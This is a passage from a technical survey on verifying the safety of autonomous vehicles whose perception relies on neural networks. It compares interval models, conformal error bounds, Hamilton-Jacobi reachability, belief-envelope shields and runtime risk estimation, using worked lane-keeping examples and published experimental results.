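Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace the single rate by a range that is meant to cover every point in the cell. Their example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and brakes only when its network detects it. They build the range in three steps:

- Divide the distances to the obstacle into cells.
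- In each cell, calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate. If there are 20 cells and all of the intervals together should hold with 95% confidence, each one needs 99.75%.
- Fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance, and widen each interval at both ends by the amount that the curve changes within the cell.

The detector that the team invented for its first experiment shows why the widening matters. It detects the obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 metres, 0.5 at 35 metres and 0.38 at 40 metres, which averages about 0.5 over a cell from 30 to 40 metres. As the number of test images grows, the confidence interval shrinks towards this average, until it excludes the true rate almost everywhere in the cell. This probability changes by 0.24 within the cell, so widening the interval by that much on each side gives a range from about 0.26 to 0.74, which easily covers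 every true rate in the cell.

The result is an *interval Markov decision process*, a model in which each transition probability may lie anywhere in a range. The model checker computes the lowest and highest probability of safety that the ranges allow. Smaller cells need less widening but contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of safety lies between the two values. The proof assumes that the fitted curve changes at least as much within each cell as the true detection rate does. A smooth curve could miss a one-metre-wide blind spot in the detector, for example. The team reports that the assumption largely held in its experiments and leaves the theory to future work.

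The second experiment used YOLO11, a recent version of the YOLO object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. The team drove a simulated car towards a parked one 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second and collected 181,000 detection results. It then tested the braking system in 500 separate runs from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the crash probability was between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence. The team compared this with what four models predicted from the detection data:

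| Model of the detector | Did its range contain the measured result? |
|---|---|
| One frequency per cell | Never |
| Confidence interval without widening | Only with small cells |
| Confidence interval of the fitted curve alone | Not with small cells |
| Confidence interval with widening | With every cell size |

The single-frequency model still produced a range because the model of the car's motion was also deliberately cautious, but the range did not contain the measured result at any cell size.

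The successful model achieves its reliability by using wide ranges, and a correct range can still be too wide to show whether a system meets its limit. In the first experiment, the team called its bounds "quite conservative" for large cells, and 70% of the widening would have been enough.

The model also still assumes that detection results are independent, drawing a new one at every step. The formula for the confidence intervals makes the same assumption about the 181,000 results, but each run supplied about 362 of them, and neighbouring frames from the same approach look much alike. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow, although the widening was large enough that this did not show in the experiment.

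### Bounding the errors instead of counting them

Another approach uses a limit on the size of the errors instead of their rates, and checks whether any sequence of errors within that limit could cause a failure. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) makes the pessimistic assumption that TaxiNet's estimates can be arbitrarily wrong. In the 15-state model above, such a network could make the aircraft turn right twice and fail, so a useful analysis needs a limit on the errors, and that limit has to come from data.

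Geng, Waite and colleagues obtain the limit from complete runs in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025). *Conformal prediction* uses held-out data to build error bounds that hold with a chosen frequency. In its simplest form, it takes the largest perception error from each recorded run and ranks these errors. With 1,500 runs and a target of 95%, the bound is the 1,426th smallest error. If a new run comes from the same source as the old ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it stays within the bound at least 95% of the time. This frequency is an average over repeated draws of both the 1,500 runs and the new one.

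Because each run counts only once, the errors within it may depend on each other in any way. A reflection that spoils 50 images in a row still produces one bad run. The method therefore does not need the confusion matrix's assumption that steps are independent.

If the network makes large errors in only a few places, a single bound for all states would be too loose everywhere else. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions and give each its own bound and its own share of the permitted 5%. With five regions, for example, if each bound holds in 99% of runs, all five hold together in at least 95%. A search program chooses the borders of the regions, and can also choose the shares, to keep the bounds tight where the system is most often. The verification tool Verisig then computes, for each time step, a set containing every state the system could reach while the errors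 stay within their bounds. If none of these sets touches the unsafe set, the reach probability is at most 5%.

The team tested the method on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. With seven regions, the verified sets were 21% smaller in total than those from the best existing method, whose bounds depend on time instead of state. But the verification took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the existing method. With only two or three regions, the new method did worse than the existing one.

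The second system is a one-tenth-scale model racing car that uses laser measurements to steer around a corner. Most of its large perception errors occur near the corner. The best result guarantees, with 95% probability, that the car stays at least 21.1 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps. The best time-based bounds gave 20.0 centimetres, so the improvement is small. Each of these calculations took around 200 hours.

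A single misreading at the edge can take the lane vehicle off the road, so the best available bound allows no misreadings. Because this approach does not count the runs that actually fail, the analysis has to treat every run that contains a misreading as a possible failure.

| Steps | True reach probability | Probability of at least one misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00975 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

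Over three steps, the vehicle meets a limit of 0.01 on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but no worst-case analysis could prove it. Half of the misreadings at the edge happen to leave the vehicle where it is, and a worst-case analysis cannot assume that they will.

Very small limits need a lot of data. With 1,500 runs, the method gives no finite bound for a target stricter than one failure in 1,501. The runs must also come from the controller under test, because a different controller would visit different states. A confusion matrix is easier to reuse. If an engineer changes the steering rule, the chance of misreading a given view stays roughly the same, as long as the new rule does not change where in each cell the aircraft spends its time.

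### Worst-case errors on a taxiway

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) go further towards the worst case with RoVer-CoRe, the method presented in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They assume that the estimated state equals the true state plus an error within fixed limits, and let an imaginary opponent choose the error at every moment.

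The method starts from a margin function $l(x)$, which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For an aircraft that must stay within 10 metres of the centre line, the margin can be 10 metres minus its distance from the line. The value $V(x,t)$ is the smallest margin that the opponent can force between time $t$ and the horizon. In steps of length $\Delta$, it satisfies

$$V(x,t) = \min\Big( l(x),\ \min_{e} V\big(x'(e),\, t+\Delta\big) \Big),$$

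where $x'(e)$ is the next state if the perception error is $e$. This works backwards from the horizon like the recursion for the reach probability, but takes the worst case over the errors where that recursion takes an average. The aircraft is safe from every state with a positive value, whatever the errors within the limits. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the continuous-time version.

The test case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second for 20 seconds and uses a network to estimate its position and heading. Its steering rule is a simple formula, so the worst error is always at one end of the permitted range, and the program can find it exactly. Each calculation took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

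The limits came from the network's errors on simulated runway images. Lin and colleagues gradually raised them to cover a larger share of the observed errors. The aircraft's starting state remained safe up to a share of 0.9968. At 0.997 the original steering rule failed, but rules with other settings still passed. Among the rules that failed, one reacted too strongly to the estimated position, so the aircraft overcorrected and left the runway. Another reacted too strongly to the estimated heading, and the aircraft drifted away while the network's output showed it as aligned.

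The figure 0.9968 is the share of errors in a test set that fell within the limits, not the probability of a safe run. If every image independently had a 0.0032 chance of an error outside the limits, the probability of at least one such error would be 0.06 in 20 images and 0.47 in 200. Many such errors would do no harm, but the analysis does not cover the runs that contain them. To turn its result into a bound on the reach probability, an engineer would need limits that hold for whole runs, such as those of Geng and colleagues.

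In another test, a rover crosses rough ground in the dark, and its position error grows until the rover switches on its headlights. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each starting state, with random errors within the limits, and the simulations missed many of the states that the worst-case analysis found unsafe. They present this as a weakness of simulation, which it is for a worst-case guarantee, but simulation can still bound the probability of a collision. If 10,000 independent runs from a state produce no collision, the collision probability for random errors of that kind is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. That state could fail the worst-case test and still comfortably meet a limit of 0.01 on the reach probability.

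### Which conclusion each method supports

| Method | Description of the errors | Result | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix (Păsăreanu and colleagues) | One rate per cell | A reach probability | Rates are exact and steps independent |
| Interval model (Cleaveland and colleagues) | A range of rates per cell | A range for the reach probability, with a confidence level | Ranges are wide enough and steps independent |
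| Conformal bounds (Geng and colleagues) | A limit per region that holds for most whole runs | Reach probability at most 5%, or no conclusion | New runs resemble the recorded ones |
| Hamilton-Jacobi analysis (Lin and colleagues) | A fixed limit | Safe or unsafe for that limit, without a probability | Errors never exceed the limit |

For a vehicle with a limit of 0.01, only the methods based on rates can take into account that most errors are harmless. They also depend most on the assumption that errors are independent, which is the assumption cameras are most likely to violate. Conformal bounds allow for persistent errors, but only if such errors are as common in the recorded runs as in real ones.

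The methods also differ in what an engineer learns from a failed test. With a confusion matrix, she can see which misreading contributes most to the probability of reaching an unsafe state and collect more training images of that kind. A failed conformal analysis may mean the vehicle is dangerous, or only that the computed sets were too large. The Hamilton-Jacobi method, when it handles the controller exactly, returns a sequence of errors that leads to the failure. She can look for images that would produce such errors, but the method does not estimate how often they occur.

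## When the error rates are uncertain or wrong

The lane vehicle's three-step reach probability is 0.00975 if its sensor misses the edge in exactly one reading out of ten. An engineer has to estimate that rate from labelled images, and the estimate can go wrong in four ways:

- Too little data. The sensor missed the edge in 10 of 100 test images, but the true rate could easily be 0.05 or 0.17.
- A change in the states visited. She collected the images with one steering rule, and the vehicle now uses another that takes it to the edge more often.
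- A change in the error rates. She took the images in summer, and the low winter sun makes the sensor miss the edge three times in ten.
- Persistent errors. One in ten is the right rate, but the misses come in long runs.

Collecting more images of the same kind helps only when the problem is too little data. Scarbro and Mangal use "control-based shift" for a change in which states the system visits. This shift mostly leaves a confusion matrix valid but can invalidate conformal error bounds. They use "deployment shift" for a change in the error rates themselves, which is harder to handle.

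### Errors that persist

Suppose the sensor is blind to the edge for a whole run with probability 0.1 and works perfectly in all other runs. An engineer who photographs the edge once in each of many runs will still count about one miss in ten. The vehicle leaves the road only in blind runs, where it always holds course and leaves within four steps with probability 0.1955. The four-step reach probability over all runs is therefore 0.1 × 0.1955, or about 0.0196.

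The table compares this with independent misses and with an intermediate case, in which the sensor goes blind and recovers at random. In that case the blind spells last five steps on average and take up a tenth of the time.

| Steps | Independent misses | Blind spells of about five steps | Blind for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.00975 | 0.0115 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.0145 | 0.0183 | 0.0196 |
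| 100 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Over two steps, the probability of leaving the road is the same whether or not the misses are independent, because the vehicle can leave the road after a single miss and has no time for a second. Over three steps, the vehicle meets a limit of 0.01 only if the misses are independent. A blind vehicle that stays on the road after one miss is still at the edge and is sure to miss again.

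Over 100 steps the order changes. Whole-run blindness can affect only one run in ten, whereas independent misses can happen in any run. The five-step spells are the worst of the three because about nine runs in ten contain at least one, and they often last long enough for the vehicle to drift to the edge and then off the road.

Assuming that successive errors are independent can make the risk look either too low or too high. A confusion matrix doesn't show which, because it counts images without recording their order. The engineer needs continuous recordings that show how long the misses last. To model lasting fog, for example, she can then add the sensor's condition to the state, which doubles the number of states.

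### Intervals instead of single rates

If the sensor misses the edge with probability $m$, independently each time, the three-step reach probability is

$$0.095\,m + 0.025\,m^2.$$

An engineer who finds 10 misses in 100 images can calculate an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for $m$. The 95% interval runs from 0.049, the rate at which 10 or more misses would have a probability of 0.025, to 0.176, the rate at which 10 or fewer would have that probability. With 95% confidence, the reach probability therefore lies between 0.0047 and 0.0175.

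This range includes the limit of 0.01, so the engineer cannot tell whether the vehicle passes. It passes if $m$ is at most 0.1025. If the observed rate stayed at one in ten, she would need about 55,000 images of the edge to bring the upper end of the interval down to 0.1025. She would need far fewer for a vehicle with a larger margin.

Scarbro and Mangal put such intervals into an *interval POMDP*, where each observation probability may lie anywhere in its interval as long as the probabilities for each state add up to one. They calculate an interval for every pair of state and reading, and choose the confidence levels so that all the intervals contain their true values at once with probability at least $\lambda$, whether or not the intervals are independent. They prefer exact intervals to the narrower Wilson intervals, which can contain the true value less often than their stated confidence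 level when samples are small.

They also present the intervals as protection against deployment shift, but that protection is largely accidental because the width of an interval reflects only the number of images. A winter miss rate of 0.12 is inside the interval for 100 images, but with 10,000 images and the same observed rate, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.094 to 0.106 and exclude it. An engineer who expects the rates to change has to widen the intervals using data from other conditions.

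These intervals also do not cover a sensor that is blind for a whole run, because its miss rate is then 1, far above 0.176. Scarbro and Mangal let the rates vary from step to step, but only within the intervals. This is still more cautious than fixing them.

### A set of possible beliefs

When the error rates are known only as intervals, the same readings are compatible with many beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal handle this with a shield, a component that blocks risky actions while the system runs. They start from a simpler shield that assumes perfect perception and lists the permitted actions for each true state. The new shield permits an action only if, under every belief compatible with the readings, the probability that the action is on the true state's list is at least a threshold $\beta$.

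Their worked example has two states that never change. Before the reading, the belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. In state 1, the raw probability interval is 0.65 to 0.95 for the reading that arrives and 0.10 to 0.30 for the other possible reading. The two probabilities must add up to one, so the first interval narrows to 0.7 to 0.9. The same reasoning gives 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2.

The new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old belief was 0.4 and the reading was as unlikely as possible in state 1 and as likely as possible in state 2:

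$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{7}{13} \approx 0.54.$$

The opposite choices give the highest value:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{27}{31} \approx 0.87.$$

Suppose an action is safe only in state 1. The shield permits it for $\beta = 0.5$ and blocks it for $\beta = 0.6$. A shield that used only the midpoints (an old belief of 0.5 and rates of 0.8 and 0.3) would calculate a belief of 0.73 and permit the action in both cases.

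With many states and steps, the exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to store. Predicting the next state is easy because it only takes weighted averages. The difficulty comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies two uncertain numbers, the predicted probability of a state and the probability of the reading in that state, and divides by an uncertain total. The resulting set can be nonconvex, and the number of corners that matter can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

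Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. The beliefs within these bounds form the *belief envelope*, which contains every possible belief and some impossible ones. They find each new bound with a linear program, an optimisation problem in which every formula is linear. To make the formulas linear, they replace each product of uncertain numbers with linear inequalities that all its possible values satisfy, and rescale the variables to remove the division. The extra beliefs can make the shield block a safe action, but never make it permit an action that it would block if it used the exact set.

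### A guarantee with two probabilities

The result is a guarantee on two levels. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability of staying in the safe set for one step after an action that the true state's list permits. Then

$$\Pr_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps}) \ge (\beta\gamma)^H\Big] \ge \lambda.$$

The outer probability is over possible sets of test images. For at least a share $\lambda$ of these sets, all the intervals contain the true error rates. The inner probability is over runs of the shielded system, given that the intervals contain the true rates.

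The inner bound weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. With $\beta = 0.95$, $\gamma = 1$ and 20 steps, it is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so the probability of reaching an unsafe state could be as high as about 0.64. To guarantee a 0.99 probability of staying safe over the same 20 steps, $\beta$ would have to be about 0.9995.

The bound is this weak because the proof counts every action that is not on the true state's list as an immediate failure. In simulations of TaxiNet with $\beta = 0.95$, 66% of runs avoided failure, while the guarantee was 36%. On a grid task called Obstacle, the figures were 94% and 28%. The theorem is correct but is of little use for predicting how the shield will perform over more than a few steps.

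### Five shields on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with four other shields. The simplest forms a belief from the latest reading alone. The second keeps one belief and updates it by Bayes' rule with the estimated rates. The third tracks 500 sampled beliefs, so it may miss the most dangerous one. The fourth, a *support-based* shield published by Carr and colleagues in 2023, tracks which states are possible but not how likely they are.

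There were four tasks:

- TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 readings, with error rates from the taxiing network's real confusion data.
- Obstacle is a 7-by-7 grid on which a robot must avoid certain cells. It has 50 states but only three readings.
- CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, has 82 states and 82 readings.
- Refuel is a 7-by-7 grid with limited fuel, in a version with 344 states and 29 readings. The readings do not reveal whether any fuel is left.

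In each task, a neural network proposed the actions. If the shield blocked one, the system took a random permitted action instead, and if the shield blocked every action, the run counted as stuck. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck, at the tested threshold with the fewest failures. The true error rates were drawn at random from the intervals.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
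|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Possible states only | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Belief envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too large | too large |

On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the shields with the lowest failure rates never let a run finish. The support-based shield treats a state with probability 0.0001 the same as one with probability 0.49. On TaxiNet, it therefore cannot guarantee safety from any starting point, and it stops almost every run at the first step. On CartPole, where each reading nearly identifies the state, all the shields that could run worked equally well.

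A second comparison used the threshold that let the most runs finish safely.

| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 64 / 0 | 12.5 / 78 | 1.5 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| Possible states only | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too large |
| Single belief | 36 / 1 | 30 / 28 | 1.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 37.5 |
| Sampled beliefs | 39 / 1 | 21.5 / 46 | 0.5 / 0 | 0.5 / 81 |
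| Belief envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 | 20.5 / 48.5 | too large | too large |

On Refuel, the simplest shield completed 97% of runs safely, while the single-belief shield did so in only 62%. Treating uncertainty more carefully therefore does not always make a system more useful.

Each figure comes from 200 runs, so a failure rate of 25.5% has a 95% interval of about 20% to 32%. Choosing the best of nine thresholds on the same runs also makes every shield with an adjustable threshold look slightly better than it is. On TaxiNet, the envelope failed more often with the stricter threshold of 0.95 (34%) than with 0.90 (25.5%). This difference may be chance, or it may be because random replacement actions are not always good.

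Scarbro and Mangal also searched the intervals for the error rates that caused the most failures. At the thresholds with the lowest failure rates, these error rates raised the envelope's failure rate on TaxiNet only from 25.5% to 27%, but raised its stuck rate from 21.5% to 34.5%. The sampled shield's failure rate rose from 26.5% to 34.5%, which suggests that sampling missed some dangerous beliefs.

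The envelope is also slow. On TaxiNet it took 83 milliseconds per decision, compared with 21 milliseconds for the sampled beliefs and about 9 microseconds for the single belief.

A separate experiment on TaxiNet added a conformal shield. For each image, the shield receives a set of states that should include the true state at a chosen frequency, and it blocks every action that would be unsafe in any of them. The error rates came from a simulated data set, so the figures cannot be compared with those above.

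| Shield | Fewest failures: fail / stuck | Most safe runs: fail / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5 / 85.5 | 75 / 0 |
| Single belief | 47 / 15 | 47 / 15 |
| Sampled beliefs | 48 / 26 | 50 / 21 |
| Belief envelope | 32 / 46 | 32 / 46 |

The conformal shield either stopped most runs or let most of them fail. It uses only the current set, so it cannot rule out a state that earlier readings made very unlikely.

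### How much drift a controller tolerates

The belief envelope and the sampled beliefs need error intervals in advance, but an engineer often has only a nominal error rate and wants to know how far it could drift before the controller becomes unacceptable. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) answer this for controllers with finite memory in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. They look for the largest $\delta$ such that every observation probability can change by up to $\delta$ without the controller's performance falling by more than a stated amount.

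For the lane vehicle, the formula above gives $\delta$ directly. With a limit of 0.01 over three steps, the miss rate can rise from 0.1 to 0.1025, so $\delta$ is only 0.0025. With a limit of 0.02, the miss rate can rise to 0.2, so $\delta$ is 0.1.

For larger models, the program finds $\delta$ by binary search, which works because a larger $\delta$ can never improve the worst case. It tries a value, calculates the worst performance within that distance, and halves the remaining range.

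Kraske and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In one, the sensor's error rates change once and then stay fixed. In the other, the change may depend on everything that has happened so far. They illustrate the difference with a rover that measures the size and texture of sand grains before deciding whether to cross. It can cross sand with large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, but gets stuck in the other two combinations.

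When the sand is large and angular, a false report of "smooth" sends the rover into the sand if it has correctly read the size as "large", but onto the safe detour if it has misread the size as "small". A fixed bias towards "smooth" therefore causes harm in the first case and prevents it in the second, while a bias that depends on the history can cause harm in both. For a 10% loss of performance, the rover's controller tolerates a fixed drift of 0.1078 and a history-dependent drift of 0.1006.

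Assuming history-dependent drift is more pessimistic than assuming fixed drift, but it makes the computation easier. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and the program handled a chain with 1.5 million states in about half an hour. For fixed drift, no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, and the program ran out of memory on some problems with only 14 states.

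The tolerated drift varies widely between tasks. In the standard Tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before it opens one. A drift of 0.0031 in the hearing probabilities lowers the value by 5%. In RockSample, where a rover decides which rocks are worth sampling, a drift of 0.14 causes the same relative loss, and even the worst possible sensor lowers the value by only 35%.

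Two controllers with the same reach probability can also differ greatly in how much drift they tolerate. Kraske and colleagues compared two rules for inspecting machine parts, one designed for a measuring device that is 99% accurate and the other for one that is about 90% accurate. With its own device, each rule accepted about one in 100 faulty parts, so their reach probabilities were about equal. But the rule designed for the less accurate device could tolerate much more measurement error before it exceeded a given limit on accepted faulty parts.

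The method assumes that readings with zero probability in the nominal model stay impossible. In the lane example, the sensor can miss the edge more often but can never start reporting "edge" at the centre. Such false alarms could matter if needless corrections can take the vehicle off the road. An engineer can include them by giving them a small positive probability there.

### One unknown model for the whole run

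A *robust POMDP* replaces exact probabilities with sets of possible ones, and the designer looks for the controller with the best worst case. To keep the calculation manageable, most algorithms let the probabilities in each state take their worst values independently of the other states, and many let them change at every step. These assumptions do not fit the effects of heavy rain or a badly mounted camera, which are related across many states and last for the whole run.

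Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study the case where the designer has a finite list of complete models, one of which is true throughout the run. She does not know which one, or how likely each is. The list might come from experts who disagree about how an endangered bird population will develop. Bovy and colleagues argue that standard robust methods are unsuitable or overly cautious here because they allow combinations of probabilities that no expert proposed.

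Their solution adds the true model's index to the hidden state. An opponent chooses the starting belief over the models, and the controller can then learn from its readings which one is true.

For the lane vehicle, the list could contain a working sensor and a blind one. If one run in ten has a blind sensor, the three-step reach probability is 0.012. If nobody knows how often sensors go blind, the engineer has to use the figure for a blind sensor, 0.12, which is ten times higher even though the vehicle and its possible faults are the same.

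Remembering past reports does not help this vehicle much. With a working sensor, it drifts from the centre one time in ten, so 30 reports of "centre" in a row have a probability of only 0.04. A controller could infer from such a sequence that the vehicle is blind, but by then a blind vehicle would have left the road in 95% of runs. To handle the fault in time, the vehicle needs a separate test of the sensor or a steering rule that is safe without the sensor.

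### Separate tables for separate conditions

If the condition is known, such as day or night, an engineer can build a separate error table for each. Suppose the lane sensor misses the edge 2% of the time by day and 18% at night, and half the test images come from each. The combined table has a miss rate of 10% and gives the earlier three-step reach probability of 0.00975. Separate tables give 0.0019 by day and 0.0179 at night. The combined figure meets a limit of 0.01, but the night figure is almost twice that limit.

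Watson and colleagues, whose separate tables for TaxiNet reflect its much lower accuracy on dark images, also show how to combine conditions within one run. They call a condition that lasts a fixed number of steps a *scenario*. For each scenario they calculate a vector $b$, which gives the probability of failure from each safe starting state, and a matrix $A$, which gives the probabilities of ending in each safe state. If scenario 2 follows scenario 1, the failure probabilities are

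$$b_1 + A_1 b_2.$$

Suppose the lane vehicle drives two steps in the dark and then one in daylight. The probability that it leaves the road during the two dark steps is 0.009, and the probability that it is at the edge after them is 0.099. From the edge, it leaves the road in one daylight step with probability 0.01, so the total probability of leaving the road is $0.009 + 0.099 \times 0.01 \approx 0.00999$. If the third step were also in the dark, the total would be 0.0179.

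The order of scenarios is often unknown in advance, so Watson and colleagues also give rules that bound the failure probability for any sequence of scenarios from a given list. In their second case study, a small racing car, the scenarios are straight track, left turns and right turns, and the bound covers tracks with unspecified layouts. Someone who knows the system has to supply the list, and any scenario missing from it, such as snow, has no table.

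### Checking a verified model somewhere new

Peper and colleagues calculate how confident an engineer can be that a model verified in one environment still applies in another. They build an interval model from data in the original environment and find the lowest probability of success that it allows. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to calculate which error rates are plausible there for each state. The confidence for a state is the probability that its new rates lie inside the old intervals.

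The original interval for the lane sensor's miss rate was 0.049 to 0.176. If 100 images from a new road contain 12 misses, and all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the miss rate on that road lies inside the interval with a probability of about 0.9. If the images contain 30 misses, that probability is below 0.01, and the old reach probability should not be used on the new road.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a simulated agent that must reach a target whose position it sees only roughly. In four data sets from the original environment, the agent always succeeded and the confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a large bias in the position estimates, success rates ranged from 2.5% to 51%, and the confidence was 0 in all ten.

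The separation is perfect, but the cases were easy. The team left out smaller biases because it was not certain whether the model still applied. Engineers most need help with those smaller biases, since a large one would show up in a handful of test drives.

The confidence for the whole system is also the median over all states. Peper and colleagues chose the median because states with little data can have very low confidence even when nothing has changed. But if the sensor fails in only a tenth of the states, the median may barely change, even if those states are next to the unsafe set. Peper and colleagues suggest that future versions could focus on the states that matter most to the verification.

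Wider intervals make it more likely that the model fits the new environment, but they lower the success probability that the model can guarantee. Peper and colleagues found this trade-off in both of their test systems.

### Do worst-case sets stop the system too often?

The common objection to worst-case sets is that a system that prepares for every possible error rate will hardly ever act. The shield experiments partly support this. When Scarbro and Mangal chose thresholds to complete as many runs as possible, 63% of TaxiNet runs finished safely with the single belief and 53% with the envelope. On Obstacle, the figures were 42% and 31%.

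On both tasks, however, the envelope reduced the failure rate by about 10 percentage points and increased the stuck rate by about 20, adding about two stops for each failure it prevented. That is worthwhile if a failure means a collision and a stop means a delay. In another series of TaxiNet runs, with error rates chosen to cause failures, the best results were 27% failures and 19.5% stuck for the envelope, and 29.5% failures and 0.5% stuck for the single belief. The envelope then added nearly eight stops for each failure prevented, and the difference in failures was small enough to be chance.

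Some of the caution is unnecessary. Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope's safety score for each action with the lowest score they could find by sampling possible beliefs. The envelope's score was lower by 0.048 on average, and by 0.063 when the sampled error rates had to stay fixed for a whole run. Part of the 0.048 gap comes from the envelope's simplified shape, though the sampling may also have missed some of the worst beliefs. The additional 0.015 comes from letting the rates change at every step, so an engineer with good reason to think they are constant can avoid it.

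Better approximations cannot remove the rest of the problem. On TaxiNet, even the single belief, which ignores the uncertainty in the error rates, fails in more than a third of runs, because several states that require different steering remain plausible after each reading. Only better perception would let the shield permit more actions without more failures.

Whether stopping is acceptable also depends on the machine. A taxiing aircraft can usually wait for help, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is in danger. If the analyst counts stopping as unsafe, the envelope's failure rate on TaxiNet rises from 25.5% to 47%, while the single belief's rises only from 36% to 37%.

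## Safety estimates made while the system runs

A reach probability calculated before a trip averages over every reading the sensor might give. Once some readings have arrived, an engineer can instead calculate the execution risk, which takes them into account. A car could use this risk to decide when to slow down, hand over to a person or switch to a simpler controller before anything goes wrong.

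In the lane example, the risk of leaving the road within two steps of the centre is 0.005. If the sensor reports "centre" after the first step, which has probability 0.91, the belief in "edge" is about 0.011 and the risk in the next step is half of that, 0.0055. If it reports "edge", which has probability 0.09, the vehicle steers back and the risk is 0. Weighting the two cases gives back the original number:

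$$0.91 \times 0.0055 + 0.09 \times 0 \approx 0.005.$$

The two kinds of risk agree in this way whenever the belief comes from the right model. Suppose the sensor misses the edge two times in ten, but the software that estimates the risk (the monitor) still uses a rate of one in ten. After a report of "centre", the monitor estimates the risk at 0.0055, but the true figure is 0.011. Over many runs, the probability that the vehicle leaves the road within two steps has doubled to 0.01, but the monitor's logged estimates average 0.0051, almost the same as before.

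### Bounding a ratio

The probability of failure given the observations is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the observations. Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, bound the two parts separately. If $p$ is an upper bound on the first and $q$ a lower bound on the second, the probability of staying safe is at least

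$$1 - \frac{p}{q}.$$

For the next step in the lane example, after a report of "centre", $p$ is 0.005 and $q$ is 0.91.

Each bound comes from a certificate whose scores depend on time as well as state. Before the system starts, a program finds a polynomial certificate for the period after the last observation. When an observation arrives, the program works backwards from it to the start and scores every state that the observation rules out as zero. Runs that contradict the observations then add nothing to either bound.

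The method needs equations for the dynamics, the distribution of the disturbances and a controller that acts on the true state. It defines an observation as certain knowledge that the state was in a particular set at a particular time. The lane sensor's "edge" report counts as an observation because the sensor never gives it at the centre. Its "centre" report rules out neither position, so the method could not use it. An engineer could get round this by making the reading part of the state, but would then need the sensor's error rates.

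The guarantee covers all future time, so the bound would be 0 for the lane vehicle, which always leaves the road eventually. It also assumes that the system has not failed yet, because someone would have noticed a failure.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on nine small systems with at most three variables. With five observations, the guaranteed probability of success rose in four systems and fell in the other five. It rose from 0.436 to 0.873 for one oscillating system and fell from 0.246 to 0.056 for another system.

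A fall like that may mean that the system was heading for an unsafe state, or only that the bound became looser. Any particular sequence of observations becomes less likely as it gets longer, so $q$ tends to shrink. If $p$ is too high by 0.001, the bound on the risk is too high by about 0.001 when $q$ is 0.91, but by 0.1 when $q$ is 0.01.

Updates after two observations took at most 0.05 seconds. After five, they took between 0.2 and 5.6 seconds, which is too slow for a vehicle that makes several decisions per second.

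### From images to a chance of safety

There may be no usable equations for a car that steers by camera. The predictor that Mao and colleagues built in 2023 needs only the last few images, and in some versions the actions as well, to estimate the chance that the car will be on the track $k$ steps later. This differs slightly from the probability of reaching an unsafe state, because a car that leaves the track and returns before step $k$ counts as safe.

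The team first trained networks on image sequences labelled with whether the system was safe $k$ steps later. Each network outputs a score between 0 and 1, but the score may be a poor estimate of the probability of safety. A predictor is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the cases to which it gives a 0.8 chance of safety turn out safe. The team therefore adjusted the scores to match the frequencies in held-out data. For one network that looked 200 steps ahead in a simulated car race, this cut the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.25 to 0.018.

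The third step puts a bound on the gap that remains:

- Sort held-out cases by score into bins of equal size.
- Draw many random samples from each bin, and compare each sample's average prediction with its share of safe cases.
- Use conformal prediction to find a bound that the gap in one more sample from the same bin will respect with probability at least 95%.

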